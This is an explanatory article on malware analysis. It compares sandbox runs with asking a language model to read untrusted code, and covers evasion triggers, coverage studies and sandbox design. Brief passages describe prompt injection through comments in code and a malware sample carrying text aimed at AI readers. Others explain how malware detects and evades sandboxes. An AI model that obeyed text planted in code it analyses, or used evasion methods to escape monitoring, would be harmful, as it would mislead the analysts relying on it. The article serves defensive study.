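# Running untrusted code in a sandbox, and asking a language model to read it instead

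## What it means to know what a program does

Malware analysis is finding out what a suspicious program does and whether it threatens the people who might run it. Such a program is untrusted code, which means the analyst has no reason to trust its author or contents. The analyst can run the file, called a *sample*, in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records the program's actions, or examine the code without running it. Human specialists and purpose-built software used to do this examination, but analysts increasingly ask a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, what the code would do.

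Both methods can produce the same description, such as "this program contacts a server and prints a version number", but the reasons to believe it are quite different.

### A toy program

A short invented program illustrates most of the difficulties. In the pseudocode below, the line that begins with # is a comment, a note for human readers that the computer skips.

```
# prints the version number and nothing else
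print "version 1.4"

total = 0
for each whole number i from 0 to 999:
    total = total + i

if (remainder of total divided by 7) is 1
   and (current year) is 2030 or later:
    print "ALARM"

text = download from the author's server
run text as a program
```

The comment at the top of the program is false. Printing ALARM stands for doing harm, and whether that happens depends partly on the loop, which adds up the integers from 0 to 999. They form 500 pairs that each sum to 999 (0 and 999, 1 and 998, and so on), so the total is 499,500. Dividing that by 7 gives 71,357 with a remainder of 1. The arithmetic half of the condition therefore always holds, and whether the program prints ALARM depends only on the date. The last two lines fetch text from a server and execute it, so whoever controls the server chooses what the program does from then on.

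### Behaviour needs an input and a machine

What the toy program prints depends on the year. Its behaviour depends on the code, the input (the data the program receives) and the environment (the machine, its operating system and clock, the network, and any other software present).

What a program does depends partly on its input. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) uses as its worked example a short contest program that reads a string of zeros and ones and prints a count. For the input 00110, the loop runs five times, and a reader can work out the answer, 9, by hand. For a string of 1,002 alternating zeros and ones, the same code prints 251,502.

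Environments are harder, because an analyst usually cannot list everything in them that matters. In *When Malware Changed Its Mind*, Avllazagaj, Zhu and colleagues studied 7.6 million recorded runs of Windows programs on 5.4 million users' computers. One program was Ramnit, a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine). On a vulnerable version of Windows 7, without administrator rights, Ramnit attacks the operating system to gain more privileges. In the process it creates many mutexes, which are locks that programs use to coordinate. With administrator rights, or on a different version of Windows, it skips this attack. Windows 7 was popular for sandboxes, so an analyst could easily have assumed that Ramnit always creates these mutexes, and then failed to recognise it on most real machines.

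A program's behavior can vary between runs without anyone intending it. The same data include 62 runs of AutoPico, a tool for pirating Windows. In 52 of them it created four files. In six it created only two, because it failed to run properly, and in the other four it created 17 to 20.

Even the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine code, is part of the environment. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a doctored compiler that plants a hidden entrance in the login program it compiles, although the source code of both programs looks clean. He concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects a user of untrusted code. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one unusual attack, but the attack does show that source code determines a program's behaviour only if the tools that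 process it work as they should.

The record of a single run is a *trace*. *A Survey on Automated Dynamic Malware-Analysis Techniques and Tools* (Egele, Scholte and colleagues, 2012) describes traces at different levels of detail. A function call trace lists the functions the program called and the values it passed to them, such as a request to create a file and the file's name. An instruction trace lists every machine instruction the processor executed. It is tedious to read but may contain information that the function call trace lacks. Malware analysts often settle for a record of the program's external effects, because an ordinary program must call the operating system to access a file or the network and can do little harm without doing so.

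If the toy program ran in 2026, a trace of its outside effects would show one printed line, one connection to a server, and then whatever the downloaded text did. The thousand additions would appear only in an instruction trace. No trace from 2026, however detailed, would contain ALARM unless someone had changed the clock or the downloaded text printed the word.

### Running and reading

*Dynamic analysis* observes a program while it runs, and *static analysis* examines it without running it. In *Static and dynamic analysis*, Michael Ernst describes dynamic analysis as precise, because there is little or no doubt about which path the program took or what values it computed. However, the results may not hold for the next run. Testing can reveal an error, but it cannot rule out errors without covering every possible input and environment.

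Traditional static analysis has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Its designers aim for *soundness*, which means that whatever the analysis reports is true on every input and in every environment. The reports are usually vaguer as a result. Ernst gives the example of a function that returns the absolute value of a number. A cautious analysis might report only that the result is not negative, or only that it is a number. A sound analysis of the toy program that did not work out the loop would report that the program *may* print ALARM. That report would be correct in every year, but the analyst still would not know whether the danger was real.

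Ernst also argues that the two methods are more alike than people usually think, since both examine only some of the possible executions and generalise from those. One common static shortcut is to consider only executions that pass through each loop once or not at all. On the toy program, this would make the ALARM line look unreachable, because the total and the remainder are both still 0 after zero passes or one. A pessimistic analysis would allow for the possibility that a skipped execution might reach ALARM, but an optimistic one would ignore the skipped executions and could mislead its user.

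A language model that reads code is doing static analysis, because nothing runs, but it lacks a sound analyser's guarantee. A sound analyser follows rules that its designers have shown to hold for all executions, whereas a language model produces the answer that its training makes likely, which may be more specific than a sound analyser's and also wrong. Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, tested this on open-source coding models. They gave each model a program and the formal rules of the language, and asked whether the program was valid and, if not, which rule it broke. The models relied on their training instead of applying the rules they were given, and did especially badly when the researchers had altered the rules. The result covers open models on one kind of task, but it is a good reason to treat a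 model's statement about what code does as a prediction. Predicting a program's output or internal values for a given input is called *execution prediction*.

### Verdicts and their errors

Analysts usually go beyond describing a program's behaviour and give a *verdict*, a label such as malicious, suspicious or benign, because someone wants to know whether to delete the file.

Malware is software with malicious intent, which makes it hard to identify from behaviour alone. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, collects official definitions from many documents, and most of them define malware by its purpose. One covers anything "intentionally included or inserted in a system for a harmful purpose", and several others describe software "intended to perform an unauthorized process". A trace records what a program did but not why. For example, the last two lines of the toy program download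 code and run it, which is also roughly what a legitimate program does when it updates itself. Egele and colleagues make a similar point about rootkits, tools that conceal files or running programs from a computer's user. They say the hiding techniques are not bad in themselves, and mention them because so much malware uses them. An analyst could therefore know every step a program takes and still have to judge whose server it contacts and what the user agreed to.

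The number of files makes the judgement harder. In 2008, according to figures that Egele and colleagues collected, the antivirus company Symantec received an average of 4,300 new samples a day and its competitor McAfee received 12,300. Many were trivial variants of known malware, which malware writers can generate automatically. No team of specialists can study thousands of files a day by hand, so companies rely on *triage*, a quick first sort to choose which samples to examine further. Much of a language model's appeal is in triage, because it can produce a readable opinion on a file without waiting for a specialist.

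A *false positive* is a benign sample that the analysis labels malicious, and a *false negative* is a malicious sample that it labels benign. Both errors can cause harm. Egele and colleagues mention antivirus updates that wrongly flagged legitimate files as malware and left operating systems unable to work. They also describe spyware aimed at a single company's executives, which could operate for a long time because no antivirus vendor was likely to receive a copy.

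NIST's *False Negative* entry gives two definitions. One is "incorrectly classifying malicious activity as benign", and the other covers any case in which a security tool fails to detect a threat that it is meant to detect. A tool that crashes or gives up on a malicious file meets only the second definition, because it has not called anything benign. Anyone who compares error rates needs to know how the researchers counted those cases. NIST's *False Positive* entry is less ambiguous, since each of its malware-related definitions describes labeling something benign as malicious.

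### Models that read and agents that act

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. It handles text as *tokens*, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and writes its answer one token at a time. Developers train it on a very large amount of text, which for most current models includes a lot of code.

The model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, called its *context window*. Anthropic's *How large is the Claude API's context window* gives the limit as one million tokens for three of the company's models and 200,000 or more for the rest, though these figures predate its newest models. 200,000 tokens is about 500 pages. The toy program would fit thousands of times over, but a large commercial application might not fit, and then a person or another program has to choose which parts to give the model. Anthropic's developer documentation,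 *Context windows*, also warns that performance on long inputs depends on what is in the window as well as how much.

A model receives everything in its window as one sequence of tokens, so it reads the toy program's comment along with the code, whereas a computer running the program skips the comment. This matters for untrusted code because the program's author wrote both. A false comment may mislead the model, and a hostile author can go further and write text that the model treats as an instruction, which is called prompt injection.

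Many models can reason in writing before they answer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines this *chain-of-thought* reasoning as the steps a model produces between its input and its final answer or action. On the toy program, a model might write down the pairing trick, get 499,500 and then do the division. Such reasoning greatly improves execution prediction. When Chen and colleagues put the same questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at two reasoning settings, it answered 74.8% correctly with high reasoning and 25.2% with reasoning at the provider's minimum. But the model still generates these steps as text, and no processor checks them for mistakes.

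The model described so far only reads. An *agent* is a model with tools that let it open files, send requests over a network or run code. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as one that can plan, carry out multi-step tasks and interact with its environment, with little or no human oversight. A model becomes an agent mostly through ordinary software around it, called the *harness*, which executes the actions the model requests and returns the results. The agent then repeatedly gathers information, acts and observes what happened.

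The distinction matters because an agent's answers can rest on a different kind of evidence. Suppose a chatbot reports that the toy program's total is 499,500. The number is a prediction if the model only read the code, but if an agent copied the loop into an interpreter and ran it, the number is an observation, as good as any other result of dynamic analysis. The two reports may be identical. Chen and colleagues switched off tools, retrieval and code execution in their tests so that the scores would measure the model's own ability to work out what code does.

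Tools let a model gather more evidence, but they also add risk. An agent that runs only the loop is doing safe arithmetic, but one that runs the whole file also executes whatever the author's server sends, so it needs a sandbox for the same reason a human analyst does. A model that only reads the code can give a wrong verdict if it is misled by text in the code, while an agent can also take a wrong action.

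Suppose one analyst runs the toy program in a sandbox in October 2026 and sees a version number, a connection and no ALARM. Another gives the code to a language model and receives a confident paragraph about what it will do. What does each analyst now have good reason to believe about the ALARM line, and about the text the server will send next month?

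## What a sandbox is and why analysts run suspicious code in one

The analyst who ran the toy program needed the sandbox to protect real machines from whatever the author's server sent, and to record what the program did. CAPE, an open-source malware sandbox, is meant to do both. Its documentation describes its goal as running an untrusted file in isolation and getting information about what the file does.

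Most of the sandboxes people use every day only contain code. A web browser restricts what the code in a web page can reach, and Android runs each app under its own user account to keep apps out of each other's files. If an app tries something forbidden, the operating system blocks it, and usually nobody studies the attempt. A malware sandbox has to allow more activity inside it, because a program that cannot touch any files may quit, and the analyst learns very little. CAPE's developers suggest leaving browsing history, cookies and documents on the machine, so that a program designed to steal such data can find some.

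### Ways to isolate a program

The *kernel* is the core of an operating system and controls the hardware. Ordinary programs have fewer privileges, and their requests to the kernel are called *system calls*.

The simplest way to isolate a program is to run it on the analyst's own computer, the *host*, and have the kernel refuse most of its system calls. A *container* also relies on the host's kernel, but gives the program its own view of the files, the network and the other running programs. A *virtual machine* is a complete computer defined in software, with its own operating system (the *guest*). An *emulator* also imitates the processor, so the sample never runs directly on real hardware.

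| Method | What the sample shares with the host | What the analyst can record |
|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions | Kernel and processor | System calls, including refused ones |
| Container | Kernel and processor | System calls and changes to the container's own files |
| Virtual machine | Processor, for most instructions | Files, memory and network traffic of a whole computer; single instructions with extra effort |
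| Full emulator | Nothing directly | The same, plus every instruction |

*Dynamic analysis of malicious code* (Bayer, Moser and colleagues, 2006) describes virtual machines as a popular choice for running suspicious code. A virtual machine runs almost as fast as a real computer, and restoring a clean copy takes much less time than reinstalling an operating system. Emulators are slower, but they can run code written for a different type of processor, and they give the analyst complete control over the sample.

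The monitoring software can run inside the guest or outside it. A monitor inside the guest can use the operating system's own lists of files and running programs, but malware with the same privileges may find it and interfere with it. Moving the monitor outside makes it much safer from the malware, but it can then read only processor registers and memory contents. The analyst has to reconstruct files and programs from this raw data, a problem Egele and colleagues call the *semantic gap*.

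Bayer and colleagues closed part of the gap with their tool, TTAnalyze. Windows gives each running program its own map of memory and, whenever it switches to a program, loads the address of that program's map into a processor register called CR3. By checking CR3, TTAnalyze could separate the sample's instructions from those of Windows and everything else on the machine. It also detected when the sample called a Windows function by comparing the current position in the code with the known starting addresses of those functions. TTAnalyze did all of this in the emulator, without changing the sample's code.

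Egele and colleagues described several ways for a program to detect an emulator, and some malware behaves differently when it does. TTAnalyze's developers had earlier called it "practically invisible" to malware, which was too optimistic.

### From TTAnalyze to CAPE

TTAnalyze ran an ordinary copy of Windows XP inside an emulator. Norman Sandbox, an early commercial product, instead replaced every Windows function that a sample might need with a simulated version. Simulating Windows speeds up analysis, but Bayer and colleagues rejected it because it is hard to make a simulation behave exactly like the real system, and any difference can break the sample or reveal the sandbox. TTAnalyze later became the basis of the malware analysis system Anubis.

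*Toward Automated Dynamic Malware Analysis Using CWSandbox* (Willems, Holz and Freiling, 2007) describes a system that monitored the sample from inside Windows, on either a virtual machine or a real computer.

Cuckoo Sandbox followed in 2010. According to Cuckoo Sandbox's *What is Cuckoo?*, it started as a Google Summer of Code project within The Honeynet Project. Version 1.0 came out in January 2014. The project split the following year, when its main developers replaced the original monitoring component and another programmer kept improving it.

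CAPE, short for "Config And Payload Extraction", grew out of that second branch. Kevin O'Reilly began it in 2015 as a tool for recovering the code and settings that malware hides. He found recording function calls was not precise enough for this, so he added a debugger, which can pause a program at a chosen instruction. The sandbox appeared in 2016, and a second version followed in 2019.

### One sample from start to finish

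An automated sandbox starts every analysis from the same clean state. Otherwise, the analyst could not tell whether two reports differed because of the samples or the machines. CAPE starts a fresh virtual machine for each analysis, and software on the host manages the process. TTAnalyze loaded a *snapshot*, the saved state of a computer that had already started up, to avoid waiting for Windows to boot.

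The sandbox then loads the sample into memory but pauses it before its first instruction to set up the monitoring software. During this pause, CWSandbox replaced the first five bytes of each Windows function the sample could call with a jump to its own monitoring code. When the sample called a function, the monitoring code examined the values passed to it, ran the displaced instructions and let the original function continue. Programmers call this *hooking*. CWSandbox could also change a function's result before the sample received it, which it did to remove itself from lists of running programs.

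Malware might try to escape by launching a second program, so CWSandbox installed the same hooks in every program the sample started. Malware can also bypass the usual Windows functions by making system calls directly, and CWSandbox monitored those too.

Even a full list of calls needs some interpretation. Windows programs use the same function, CreateFile, to create a new file and to open an existing one. To find out which had happened, TTAnalyze inserted a function call into the running sample to check whether the file already existed. Kruegel (2014) points out in *Full System Emulation* that calls may also show that a program read a file but not what it did with the data. For this reason, some sandboxes also record the instructions between calls.

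Deciding whether to let the sample use the internet is harder. If the operator blocks all traffic, a worm that sends spam cannot find a mail server, so the report will not show any spam. If the operator allows all traffic, the worm may send spam to real people. Egele and colleagues describe two compromises. The sandbox can provide fake versions of common services, such as mail and file servers, though programs that wait for commands from their owner will then probably do nothing. Or it can allow real connections but filter out attacks and limit the amount of traffic.

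Sandboxes differ in how much internet access they give a sample. Cuckoo Sandbox's *Per-Analysis Network Routing* lists six network settings that an operator can choose for each sample. One gives full internet access, which the developers call the "dirty line". Another sends traffic through private networks in different countries to test whether the sample behaves differently depending on where it appears to be. Trend Micro, a security company, tells users of its sandbox that internet access improves the analysis because samples can contact the servers that control them. DRAKVUF Sandbox keeps internet access off by default, according to its *Advanced configuration*.

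Most malware keeps running for as long as the computer does, so the sandbox has to stop it at some point. A short time limit lets the operator test more samples, but it may cut off a program that starts slowly. Egele and colleagues report that one system, Nicter, ran each sample for 30 seconds and analysed 150 to 250 samples a day. At 250 samples, that is about two hours of running time. Resetting the machine and other management tasks took up the other 22 hours.

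Finally, the sandbox writes a report and resets the machine. TTAnalyze's report had sections on files, the Windows registry (where Windows keeps its settings), background services, other programs and network traffic. CAPE adds screenshots and copies of the computer's memory, and it compares the recorded behaviour with patterns from known malware to help classify the sample. If the sandbox has stored all changes separately from the original disk, it can reset the machine simply by discarding them.

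### What a run of the toy program records

If an analyst ran the toy program in October 2026, a sandbox with internet access might produce a record like this invented one:

```
 0.0 s   program starts
 0.1 s   prints "version 1.4"
 0.1 s   reads the system date: 7 October 2026
 0.2 s   connects to the author's server
 0.4 s   receives 2,100 bytes of text
 0.4 s   runs the text as a program
 0.5 s   (actions of the downloaded text)
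60.0 s   time limit; sandbox stops the machine
```

The false comment and the thousand additions don't appear, as they wouldn't in any trace of outside effects. The third line, which shows the program reading the date, may be the most useful, because a program that only printed its version number would not need the date. An analyst who noticed this line might check what the program does with it.

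The network setting determines what the sandbox records next. Without a network, the connection fails and the program has no text to run. With fake services, the program may connect and run whatever placeholder text the sandbox provides, which would tell the analyst little about the author's plans. Only a live connection can retrieve the real text, and the sandbox saves a copy in its record of network traffic. That copy is good evidence of what the server sent that day, but the analyst still can't know what it will send later.

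### Why analysts run code instead of only reading it

Most malware is harder to read than the toy program. Analysts rarely have its source code, so they usually work from the machine code, and many malware authors hide even that by *packing* the program. A packer compresses or encrypts the original program and stores it as data in a new file with a short routine. When someone runs the file, the routine restores the original program in memory and runs it. A packer that picks a new encryption key each time can produce any number of files that look different but do the same thing. Egele and colleagues cite studies from 2007 and 2008 that found a large share of malware was packed, and they report that multiple layers of packing were becoming more common.

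A specialist or language model reading a packed file will find the unpacking routine and a block of what looks like random data. They may be able to tell that the file is packed, but this does not settle whether it is malicious, because developers of legitimate software use similar techniques to protect their work. Packing is much less of an obstacle in a sandbox, since the program has to unpack itself before it can do anything else.

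Running a packed program also allows an analyst to recover the hidden code. One general method takes advantage of the fact that the program must write its real code into memory before executing it:

1. The sandbox marks all of the program's memory as executable but not writable.
2. When the program tries to write to a block of memory, the processor raises an error. The sandbox catches it and makes that block writable but no longer executable.
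3. When the program tries to execute that block, the processor raises another error. The restoring routine has now finished, and the original code is in memory for the sandbox to copy.

The sandbox repeats these steps if there are more layers. CAPE also unpacks samples automatically with its own tools, and the analyst can then read the recovered code as usual.

Packing is one form of *obfuscation*, which means changing a program to make it harder to understand without changing what it does. Bayer and colleagues describe several others. Some insert meaningless bytes that disrupt the translation of machine code into readable instructions. Others replace a number with a calculation that always gives that number but is hard for an analysis tool to work out. The toy program's loop is a mild example of the second kind. Obfuscation of this kind makes little difference to a sandbox, because the computer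 performs the calculation whether or not anyone understands it.

Bayer and colleagues' conclusion that dynamic analysis is "immune to obfuscation attempts" is fair for instructions that run, but obfuscation can still hide those that don't. For example, if the toy program's author had obfuscated the test for the year 2030, running the program in 2026 would not have helped anyone understand the test.

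A recorded effect is also strong evidence. If a sandbox records a program deleting files, an analyst can be sure that the program can delete files without understanding its code. Bayer and colleagues tested TTAnalyze on ten common malware samples and compared its reports with descriptions published by Kaspersky Lab, an antivirus company. Four reports matched the descriptions completely. Three differed, and when the researchers checked these by hand, they found that TTAnalyze was correct and could not reproduce the behaviour Kaspersky described. The differences may have arisen because malware sometimes picks file names at random, or because the researchers had slightly different versions of the malware.

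In the remaining three cases, TTAnalyze missed some changes to the Windows registry because the samples had used a separate Windows program to make them, and TTAnalyze was watching only the samples. Ten samples is a small test, and the tool's developers ran it themselves, but the only mistakes they found were omissions.

### Does this still work on AI-enabled malware?

Most of this research is more than a decade old, and malware authors can now use language models to write code. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) provides the most direct recent evidence on whether established methods still work. Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, including a sandbox called WildFire.

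The team collected 405 samples with some connection to AI. They ranged from ransomware (malware that locks up files and demands payment) that used a language model to ordinary malware with "ChatGPT" in the file name. The team then searched for them in Palo Alto's records from its customers' computers between December 2024 and June 2025. Only 12 (3%) turned up, and the company's software raised an alert for each. Most of the rest were demonstrations by researchers, files organisations used to test their own defences, or conventional malware with AI branding.

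One of the 12, a fake recipe application called Recipe Lister, reached more than 50 organisations. Its digital signature looked valid, so static checks at first treated it as legitimate. It was still suspicious because few of the customers' programs came from that signer and the file's contents looked almost perfectly random, which suggests packing or encryption. Neither is proof of malice, however. According to Unit 42, the definitive classification came from WildFire's sandbox analysis.

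Unit 42 concludes that none of the samples required a new detection method, and that AI changes how people write malware but not how it runs. This conclusion deserves caution because the company was assessing its own products, and its data from customers' computers end more than a year before the report. The samples also came from published research, a public malware repository and WildFire, so someone had already found them, and a study like this cannot measure how much AI-enabled malware has gone unnoticed.

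The conclusion is still plausible for programs that a language model only helped to write, because a sandbox records a deleted file no matter who wrote the code. It is less convincing for programs that query a language model while they run, because, like the toy program, they get instructions from a server, and those instructions may change between runs. Unit 42's collection included some of these programs, but few if any seem to have reached customers. Most of the 12 were versions of the FunkSec ransomware, which researchers believe a language model helped to write.

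### When containment fails

A sandbox is itself software, so it can have flaws that a sample might exploit to escape. According to the consultancy NII Consulting, version 1.1 of Cuckoo handled file paths incorrectly, which could allow an attacker to run code remotely. The developers fixed the problem in late 2014. Containers carry an additional risk because the sample sends its system calls to the host's own kernel, where a flaw could give the sample control of the host.

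The operator can also set up the sandbox wrongly. Incidents at AI developers in 2026 showed that test environments the developers had thought were isolated were not. Cuckoo Sandbox's network settings make this kind of mistake easy. The default setting, "none", means only that Cuckoo adds no network rules of its own, though it sounds as if it cuts the sample off from the network. If someone has already configured the host to pass traffic from its virtual machines to the internet, as Cuckoo's documentation explains how to do, the sample will have full internet access and can contact the host. To block the traffic, the operator has to choose "drop" instead.

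## What a sandbox run can miss

A sandbox run that shows nothing harmful proves a program safe only if the run reached all the code that matters, lasted long enough, took place on a machine like a real victim's, and received what the author's server sends to victims. The toy program prints ALARM only from 2030 onwards, so its October 2026 run can go perfectly and still miss the harmful behaviour.

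A condition that must hold before a program shows some behaviour, like the test for the year 2030, is called a *trigger*.

### Code that never runs

Real malware has date triggers too. Moser, Kruegel and Kirda, in *Exploring Multiple Execution Paths for Malware Analysis*, mention the Michelangelo virus, which does its damage only on 6 March, the artist's birthday. They also print a fragment of the Blaster worm, which floods a target with traffic if the day of the month is above 15 and the month is August or later. Those conditions hold on 78 days a year, so an analyst who ran Blaster on 1 January would see no attack.

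Other triggers depend on files or messages. The Kriz virus first copies itself into a Windows folder and stops. It does harm only if it finds that copy already there on a later run. Bots, which a remote owner controls, may accept more than a hundred commands and do very little until one arrives. One version of the Plexus worm ran its harmful code only if its own file name contained particular text, and the name of the copy that Moser and colleagues tested did not contain it.

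In *Does Every Second Count?*, Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues measured how much of a program's code a run usually reaches. Between November 2019 and May 2020 they ran 100,000 Windows files, 86,000 of them malicious, for up to 15 minutes each. Their emulator recorded which *basic blocks* ran. A basic block is a stretch of instructions that the processor normally executes from start to finish without branching. To estimate each program's total code, they copied its memory just before it ended and counted the blocks in the copy. A run typically reached 10% to 40% of the code, and about 22% overall.

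The benign programs ran an average of 24% of their code, so a low share is not suspicious in itself. Every program contains code for errors and rarely used options. But a clean report covers only the code that ran, and in most of these runs that was less than half the program.

### How long is long enough?

Some malware delays its harmful actions until a sandbox's fixed time limit has passed. To find out what limits companies use, Küchler and colleagues wrote a harmless program that contacted their server every ten seconds. They submitted it to several online sandboxes and to VirusTotal, a service that checks uploaded files with many antivirus products. Within a month, 32 sandboxes had run it. Twenty-three ran it once, for between 30 seconds and four minutes, and five ran it repeatedly for two to three minutes at a time. The other four shortened the program's pauses, so that all its messages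 arrived in a burst. In 28 of the 32 sandboxes, a program that waited five minutes before acting would not have acted before the run ended.

Few malicious samples took advantage of this. About 14% asked Windows to pause them at least once, but only 3.1% paused for more than three minutes in total. Most malware also ran most of its code early. After one minute, the runs had reached 97% of the code they would reach in fifteen minutes, and after three minutes they had reached 99%. The last five minutes added 0.2%. The number of system calls kept rising throughout, mostly because the malware repeated the same operations, as when ransomware encrypts one file after another with the same few instructions.

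Longer runs did not improve automatic verdicts either. Küchler and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, on samples that ran for at least five minutes. It rated a random malicious sample as more suspicious than a random benign one with probability 0.968 using system calls from the first minute, and 0.965 using calls from the first five minutes. They recommend running samples for two minutes, adjusted for how much the sandbox slows programs down.

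That is sensible advice for triage, but it doesn't make a clean two-minute run good evidence of safety. The 97% is a share of the code that ran within fifteen minutes, which was only about a fifth of the code in the programs. By this measure the toy program might reach 100% in under a second without printing ALARM. Küchler and colleagues also excluded about a tenth of the malicious samples because those samples did too little. Some were probably broken, but the group would also include malware that recognised the emulator and quit.

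### A machine unlike the victim's

A program can examine the machine it runs on and behave differently in a sandbox. It may look for virtual hardware, since the software that imitates a computer often leaves its name on the imitated parts. It may also look for signs of human use, such as a moving mouse. It can get the machine's rough location from its network address, and may be able to identify the target from a user name or an installed application.

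Malware can stop early in a sandbox even if its author wasn't thinking of sandboxes. Blackmoon, which attacks bank customers, tries to insert its code into particular programs and stops if none of them is running. None of those programs was running on Küchler and colleagues' machines, so their 3,911 Blackmoon samples ended quickly.

Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a sample with several such checks. Its author called it Skynet, and someone uploaded it to VirusTotal in June 2025. Skynet attracted attention because it contains text addressed to AI models, but it also tests its surroundings before it does anything else. It stops if it finds a certain file, or if someone runs it from outside the temporary files folder. It then looks for signs of a virtual machine in the processor, the firmware, the disk, the system's environment settings, the network adapter and the list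 of running programs. Even on a physical computer, an analyst who ran Skynet from the desktop would have seen nothing, because the file was in the wrong folder.

Skynet looks unfinished. It prints the data it collects on the screen instead of sending it anywhere, and Check Point Research suspects it was an experiment. It shows which checks one author put together, but it is little evidence of how common those checks are.

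Maffia, Nisi and colleagues (2021) ran 183,340 Windows programs for *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques*, the best measurement of how often malware uses evasion techniques. Their tool, Pepper, could recognise 53 published techniques. It also gave false answers to checks that would have exposed the set-up, because a program that detected it might have stopped before running its other checks. In 2016, 32.0% of the malware that started used at least one technique. The share fell to 29.8% in 2018 and reached 40.4% in 2020. Among benign programs it was 8.4%.

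These figures leave out four of the most common techniques, such as reading the position of the mouse pointer, because ordinary software also uses them for legitimate purposes. When Maffia and colleagues switched off Pepper's false answers to these four, or gave answers that should have indicated that the program was being analyzed, 92% of samples behaved as before, compared with only 4% when they did the same for three debugger checks.

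The 40% includes techniques that mainly obstruct a human analyst, such as erasing part of the program's description from memory, and excludes any technique that nobody had published, so it is not the share of malware that would hide from a sandbox. Checks for virtual machines became less common over the five years. Maffia and colleagues suggest this is because many companies now run their servers on virtual machines, so malware that avoids them loses victims. Skynet still inspects the network adapter for signs of a virtual machine, although that technique, the most common in 2016 and 2017, had dropped out of the top 20 by 2020.

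Even a run on a real user's computer may not show what a program will do on another. Using the records from 5.4 million computers described earlier, Avllazagaj and colleagues counted the actions, such as creating a file or changing a setting, in each run of the same program. The action counts in the middle half of runs spanned a range of 59 for the median malware sample and 8 for the median benign program. For at least half of the malware, 30% of the actions in one run did not appear on other machines.

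The variation is large enough to cause errors in other tools. When Avllazagaj and colleagues repeated a well-known method for sorting malware into families by behaviour, it put runs of the same file in different groups for a third of the samples. They included only programs that had appeared on at least ten machines, so their figures don't cover malware that attacks a single target.

### Servers that are silent or change their answers

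Even a sandbox with full internet access may record little if the program's server is offline by the time an analyst runs the file. One malicious version of Kuaizip stopped downloading programs around the second week of April 2018, though it kept acting on the user's computer. An analyst who first ran it in May would have seen only part of what it did to earlier victims. Küchler and colleagues ran each sample on the day it first reached VirusTotal to make this less likely.

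Running a sample too early can also mislead. Avllazagaj and colleagues describe a remote-control tool that installed six files on its victims' machines before 16 March 2018. On 3 April it began installing ten more, including three new programs. An accurate sandbox report from early March could still have missed most of the files.

Network behaviour also takes longer to appear than new code. In a 2011 experiment that Küchler and colleagues cite, Rossow and colleagues ran malware for up to an hour. The first five minutes revealed only 23.6% of the network addresses the samples eventually contacted. Two minutes may therefore be long enough to classify a sample but too short to find all the servers a company should block.

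### The chance of missing a trigger

A simple calculation shows how little a series of clean runs may prove. Let *p* be the share of environments in which a trigger fires, and suppose the analyst picks an environment at random for each run. One run misses the trigger with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, the probabilities multiply, so all of *n* runs miss it with probability

(1 − p)^n

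If a trigger fires in 1% of environments, the chance that 50 runs all miss it is 0.99^50, or about 60%. Bringing that chance below 5% takes 299 runs. As a rule of thumb, limiting the chance of missing a rare trigger to 5% takes about 3/p runs, where p is the fraction of environments in which it fires.

| Share of environments where the trigger fires | Chance that 7 runs all miss it | 50 runs | 300 runs |
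|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47.8% | 0.5% | almost zero |
| 1% | 93.2% | 60.5% | 4.9% |
| 0.1% | 99.3% | 95.1% | 74.1% |

In practice the odds are usually worse, because sandbox runs are not independent. Each run starts from the same clean state, so 50 runs in one afternoon share a version of Windows, a set of imitated hardware, a date and probably a network address. If the trigger depends only on things they share, the 50 runs count as one, and the chance of missing it is 99%. Doing ten runs on each of five different machines lowers that chance to 0.99^5, or about 95%.

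For example, Blaster's date condition holds on 21% of days, so 50 runs on randomly chosen days would almost certainly reveal the attack, but 50 runs all on 1 January would not.

The calculation also assumes that the analyst samples from the same environments that victims use. If a program stops on every virtual machine, its trigger may fire on most victims' computers but never in the sandbox, however many virtual machines the analyst uses. But an analyst who chooses environments deliberately can do far better than chance. For example, the toy program prints ALARM in a single run if the clock is set to 2030, though the analyst has to know to change the clock.

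### What the remedies cost

Avllazagaj and colleagues tested how well the traces malware leaves on a few machines identify the same malware on others. File names from one machine matched 82% of the other runs on average, and file names from three machines matched about 90%. The gains levelled off after about three machines for file names and about seven for folder names. They recommend running each sample on at least three differently configured virtual machines and repeating the analysis every three weeks, although running it on a different machine usually reveals more than running it again later.

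Running a file on seven machines takes about seven times as much computing time as running it on one, and a result that arrives three weeks later is no use to someone deciding whether to open a file today. The recommendation is also meant for recognising malware already active on users' computers. Seven machines may be enough for that, but they would usually miss a trigger that fires on one machine in a hundred, as the table shows.

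A physical computer has no virtual hardware for malware to detect, so eSecurity Planet's *When Malware Does Math* recommends testing on physical machines. It also recommends running their clocks fast to trigger malware that waits before acting. But physical machines are harder to monitor and to use in large numbers, and they would not have satisfied Skynet's folder check or Blaster's date condition.

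The alternative is to keep the virtual machine but give the program false information about it, as Pepper does. Pepper shortened the pauses that programs requested, then moved forward the clocks they could read so that the full time appeared to have passed. Programs monitored this way took more than twice as long on average to reach the same point, and Pepper can only counter checks that its developers know about.

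An operator who runs each sample for fifteen minutes instead of two can analyse only about a seventh as many, ignoring the time needed to reset the machines. Küchler and colleagues' results suggest that the extra time would reveal little new code. Shortening a sample's pauses takes much less machine time and deals with the simplest delays, yet only four of the 32 sandboxes they tested shortened them.

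*Exploring both sides of a branch.* Moser and colleagues extended TTAnalyze to try to find triggers without waiting for them to occur. The extended system labels the data that a program reads from outside, such as the date, the contents of a file or a message from a server, and tracks the labels as the program copies the data and calculates with it. When the program uses labelled data to choose between two branches, the system saves a snapshot of the program's memory. The program continues along the branch that the real data selects. When it is about to finish, the system restores the snapshot, changes the data so that the program takes the other branch, and lets it continue.

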